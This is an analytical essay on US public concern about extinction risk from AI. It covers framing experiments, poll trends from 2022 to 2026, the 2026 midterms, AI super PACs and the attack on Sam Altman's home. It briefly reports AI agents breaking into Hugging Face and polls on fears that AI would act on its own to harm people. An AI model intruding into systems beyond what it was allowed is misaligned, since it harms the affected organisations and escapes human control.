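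The experiment does not show that frightening coverage of AI is harmless. The article warned that an insurer might raise a depressed customer's fees or an employer might reprimand bored staff, which are far lesser dangers than extinction. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. It compared 88 students who read about the dangers with 88 who did not. If the frightening frame had raised concern by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings of AI's capability, an experiment of this size, with answers as varied as these students' were, would have detected the effect only about 45 percent of the time.

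The students' written answers suggested that many understood AI through films about threatening computers and killer robots. In *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter examined whether such films affect opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They explain in Good Authority that campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots" and that journalists have taken up the imagery.

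Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of the films before asking their opinion strengthened this opposition, mainly among those who had watched the most. Only the reminders were assigned at random, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of reminders than about the effect of the films. People who already distrust machines may choose to watch more of these films.

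In a separate survey, Carpenter described the campaign to some people as one to stop "killer robots" and to others as one to ban fully autonomous weapons, and support was about the same in both groups. She concluded that people fear these weapons because of what they are, and that campaigners use this fear but don't create it. This is some evidence that a lurid name isn't enough to cause a panic. The finding may not apply to superintelligence, though, which may be harder to fear under any name than a machine that decides whom to shoot.

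Few researchers have randomly assigned people to watch whole films. Appel and colleagues showed some people a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a stronger sense that such robots were relevant to them. So a film can make a strange technology feel familiar, which may work against campaigners who hope films will frighten people.

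Stories can also affect what people think it is acceptable to do. *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. The experiments weren't about AI, and justifying violence is very different from committing it, but the results give some support to the worry about what a few listeners will do after a warning. Transformer's point that decades of existential language in the climate movement produced little violence deserves more weight, because it is about what people did.

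### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes of the warning. Georgiadis says she didn't investigate how long the effects she found lasted, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects tended to persist. Johanna asked what people intended to do in the next six months, but reports no follow-up on whether they did it. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience the same night. So there is no measurement of how much of the effect of a warning about existential risk from AI remains after a few weeks.

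Research on climate change gives a reason to expect people to do less than they promise. Jessica Nolan surveyed people before and after they watched *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. The film increased their knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce emissions, but when she questioned viewers again a month later in one study, that willingness hadn't necessarily turned into action. Trippenbach and colleagues cite her research to support using films to mobilise the public.

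The rate at which an effect fades matters a lot for outreach. Suppose half of Georgiadis's rise of 6.8 points disappears in the first month and the rest is permanent. The warning is then worth 3.4 points for good, and campaigners should try to reach as many new people as they can. If the effect instead keeps halving every month, what remains after six months is

$$\frac{6.8}{2^6} \approx 0.1 \text{ points,}$$

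and campaigners would have to keep warning the same people. A survey after one month would find 3.4 points in either case, so somebody would have to ask a third time.

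## Does outreach raise concern, or do events, and does concern carry political weight?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning because the researcher decides who hears it. Between 2022 and 2026, Americans heard that AI might kill them in the same months as they tried new chatbots, read about AI agents breaking into companies and saw videos paid for by campaign groups. Several of these probably made people more worried, so it is hard to say what the campaigners achieved.

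### Warnings and events in the same months

Here is the share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, alongside some events between surveys.

| Between surveys | Share naming AI | Events | Warnings and outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | ChatGPT spreads; OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The pause letter; Yudkowsky's article in *Time* |
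| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | Hinton leaves Google | The extinction statement |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | News of suicides linked to chatbots | AI 2027; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; paid videos |
| December 2025 to the end of summer 2026 | 24% to 34% | Attack on Sam Altman's home; AI agents break into Hugging Face | *The AI Doc*; more paid videos |

The share rose by more than a percentage point a month in the early days of ChatGPT, and by about a point a month in the period that included the Hugging Face break-in. It rose by only a quarter of a point a month in the year after April 2023, even though the extinction statement came out that year and Trippenbach and colleagues think it got more attention than any other warning. This suggests that events affect the share more than letters do.

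This evidence is weak, though. The surveys were small, so the slow year may not have been as slow as it looks. The pause letter came out only weeks before the April 2023 survey, so it could have caused part of the early rise. The extinction statement may have made many people think of AI in June 2023 and been forgotten by the following spring.

Many of the causes were both events and warnings. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, newspapers reported it, and he was also telling people that AI might kill them. The same is true of company leaders' calls for a slowdown that month. Campaigners also pay for more videos when the public is already interested, and reporters covering a break-in call the experts whom campaigners have spent years introducing to them.

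Outreach and events may also reinforce each other. Suppose paid videos alone would raise awareness by 1 point and a break-in alone would raise it by 4, but both together raise it by 10, because people who have seen the videos understand why the break-in matters. A campaigner could correctly say that the videos added 6 points, since awareness would have risen by only 4 without them, and a sceptic could correctly say that the break-in added 9, since awareness would have risen by only 1 without it.

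### How to tell the causes apart

A campaign group could measure the effect of its advertising by running ads in a random half of its target cities and surveying people in all of them. National news about a break-in would reach every city, so a clear difference between the halves would have to come from the advertising.

The survey would have to be large. Suppose one person in ten sees the advertised video, and it leads an extra 20 percent of those viewers to name AI as a cause of extinction. Awareness in the city then rises by only 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 24 to 26 percent, the group would need about

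$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.26 \times 0.74)}{0.02^2} \approx 7{,}300$$

people in each half, or nearly fifty times the Observatory's usual sample in total. It would need even more if people in the same city tend to think alike.

A *panel survey*, which questions the same people repeatedly, could also help show whether outreach affects how people react to events. If concern rose more after the July break-in among people who had watched a sponsored video in the spring than among those who hadn't, the video may have made them react more strongly to the news. But the viewers may already have been following AI more closely, so randomly assigned advertising would provide more convincing evidence.

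Pollsters could separate the effects of different events by interviewing some people every day. A campaign that has run for a year hardly changes over a weekend, so a jump in concern between Friday and Monday would probably be due to the news. But Coxon's resignation and the call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came only a few days apart, so even daily interviews might not separate their effects.

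The cheapest method is to ask people where they heard of the danger, but they may not know. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *Terminator*, a film from the last century in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". A pollster would have to record the film as his source, even though that summer's news may have prompted him to think of it.

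People also remember a message better than who delivered it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a poll two weeks later, 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026).

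### Opinions that hardly moved

The events of 2026 may not have transformed what Americans think of AI, since some polls taken before and after them show little change. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from the end of March. The attack on Altman's home, the break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the companies' calls to slow down all happened between those two polls.

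The flat figure shows that six months of alarming news can leave people's overall opinion of the technology unchanged. But the question was about daily life, so fear of extinction may still have changed.

In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, the margin of error on that rise is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

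Navigator Research, by contrast, found that Americans viewed AI more favourably after weeks of warnings from the industry's leaders. In its September survey, 42 percent viewed AI favourably and 51 percent unfavourably. In the first days of October, after the warnings, the figures were 46 and 45 percent.

Its figures for particular groups may explain why. Subtracting unfavourable from favourable views gives these results:

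| Group | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

Both groups had become more negative about AI by September and returned to their earlier views a few weeks later. This is consistent with a scare that wore off, which would suggest that one frightening month is not enough to keep people worried. But the change could have begun at any time after December, and results for small groups vary more than results for the whole sample. Republicans may also have been following President Trump. He had called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and had hosted technology executives at the White House shortly before the October survey.

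On election day in November, two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. Quinnipiac's figure five weeks earlier was 53 percent, but it had asked all adults about their own lives, so the gap of about 14 points is not good evidence of a steep rise in concern.

The wording of a question affects the answers. In an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 49 percent said it was bad for them personally.

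### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation. In that survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

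Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

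That 30 percent may encourage MIRI, though many of those respondents may have been imagining a pause of a few months for inspections.

Large majorities also support rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Pollsters usually add a phrase like this to make people weigh a drawback. Here it may have given them a second reason to agree instead, because most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

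Reuters/Ipsos posed a harder choice, asking whether it was more important to make sure that AI is safe or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. Sacks's argument about the race with China evidently hasn't persuaded most people, though they might answer differently if China released a better model than any American one.

### Where extinction ranks

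The ABC poll asked 2,545 adults in October about the risks of AI's growth. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 percent that many jobs would disappear, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 percent that inequality would increase. Human extinction came last, at 33 percent.

This supports the Seismic Foundation's finding that extinction ranks below the public's other worries about AI, and it comes from pollsters with no outreach strategy to defend. But a third of the country still sees a high risk of extinction, which is a lot of people. ABC also asked how high each risk was, and a person may think extinction is the least likely of the five but the most important to prevent.

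AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This suggests that worry about control can compete with worry about jobs, though "human control" is vague enough to cover both a runaway superintelligence and an insurer that lets software reject claims. A campaigner who wants to talk about misalignment could still start with human control, without pretending that her main interest was jobs.

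None of these polls compares AI with hospitals, prices or immigration. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 do, up to a point.

### What voters did in November

CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list. The economy came first and the state of democracy second, though immigration came second among Republicans.

More voters chose AI when they could name more than one issue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. Because voters could name several major factors, these figures don't show how many votes data centres decided.

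Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio. In the article's own August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65 percent opposed having data centres in their community. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of water and electricity.

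The reason closest to existential risk was broad distrust of AI and the industry, which 13 percent expressed. So the ballot measures are good evidence that familiar harms bring out voters, as the third camp expected, but they give little reason to think that many of those voters fear extinction. Companies may respond by building abroad, though days after the election Trump threatened to penalise American companies that do.

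Opposition to data centres may have helped the Democrats win Congress. In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

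But Trump's approval was 38 percent in CBS's early results, on course to be the lowest of any president at a midterm, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their choice. Democrats would probably have done well even if data centres had not been an issue. Some people may also have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked were attacking them.

Extinction did come up in one victory speech. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own technology might wipe out humanity. He used the warning to attack the rich, which is roughly how Alex McCoy of Humans First wanted to combine the two causes. It is unclear whether the speech would leave listeners worried about superintelligence or only about billionaires.

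### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in these elections. Leading the Future favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which shares its name with the firm that polled for Politico, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

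Their win rates are weak evidence of whether their spending affected the results. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

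The donors did worse in close races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine. That count combines the two industries, however, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by Public First. A bad year for Republicans explains these losses better than a revolt against AI money does.

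The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety. A company could still cite Bores's defeat to frighten politicians away from regulation.

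The victory hurt the industry's side. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

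### How an issue in ninth place can still matter

An issue can influence politicians without being voters' top concern, provided that the people who care about it mostly agree. Suppose 2 percent of voters would change sides over AI regulation, and four in five of them want more of it. A candidate who supports regulation gains 1.6 percent of the vote and loses 0.4. Her net gain of 1.2 points is also her opponent's loss, so her margin improves by 2.4 points. That would decide some close races, even though the issue didn't change how the other 98 percent voted.

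Politicians seem to have noticed the public's concern. About a week after Coxon's resignation, Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). After the election, Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

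Issuing a subpoena is easier than passing a law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever got through. The industry can therefore stop a bill by blocking it at any one stage. Public support makes blocking a bill more embarrassing, but the bill still has to pass every stage.

### Sanders, Bannon and the two parties

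Campaigners need Republicans to get past those obstacles. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both signed the declaration of AI priorities, and both called for federal action as the September panic spread. The other signatories include the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, labour unions and a conservative think tank, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer, which adds that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

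A coalition like this can agree on a principle long before it agrees on a bill. Sanders and Bannon could both want humans to stay in charge of AI but disagree about which humans should be. An alliance between famous people also doesn't show that their followers support it.

Ordinary Democratic and Republican voters agree on quite a lot. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, though they differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. A campaigner who wants support from both parties should therefore talk about control and jobs, and be careful with the environmental case against data centres, even though 58 percent of Republicans in the ABC poll opposed having one in their community.

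On other questions, Democrats are clearly more worried:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI (ABC) | 80% | 54% |

The gap on extinction is 16 points, compared with 10 between Harris and Trump voters in Politico's September poll. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that the parties are moving apart. But Republican voters are now less worried, even though right-wing outlets had mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones up to late 2024. Trump's dismissal of the warnings is a likely reason, and if so, he has contributed more to the division than the campaigners have.

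Republicans are also divided. Eighty percent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, but only 49 percent of other Republicans did.

Neither party has yet established itself as the one voters trust on AI. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle it, as did 39 percent in the AP-NORC poll. In Navigator Research's survey, 44 percent trusted neither or were unsure, more than twice the 20 percent who said so about immigration. Democrats have just won an election in which many of them attacked technology companies, and they may try to make AI a Democratic issue. That would help them get a bill through the House but make it harder to get 60 votes in the Senate.

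### The attack on Altman's home

The attack of 10 April 2026 tested how the camps would respond when someone who had written about existential risk was accused of violence. According to Transformer, police arrested the 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

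OpenAI's Chris Lehane had some basis for blaming the "doomers", since an online account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, whose chat group the suspect had used, said violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". People in AI were generally quick to condemn the attack.

Many people outside the field applauded the suspect. On Instagram, some users asked under their full names where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Transformer compares this to the admiration many young people expressed for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. The suspect's admirers seem to have been angry at billionaires, and probably few of them had read Yudkowsky. Warnings about extinction may have influenced the suspect, but they don't explain why people showed support afterward.

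Both sides used the attack as evidence for what they already believed. Lehane concluded that campaigners should tone down their warnings. Transformer concluded that campaigners should build a broad movement, because joining a campaign or voting for a ban gives people a way to act on their anger without violence. That is plausible, but the suspect had already found a group that organises peaceful protests.

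The attack doesn't seem to have turned the public against the campaigners' demands, since five months later far more people favoured a slowdown than opposed one. Support might have been higher without the attack. To find out, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question the week before the attack and the week after.
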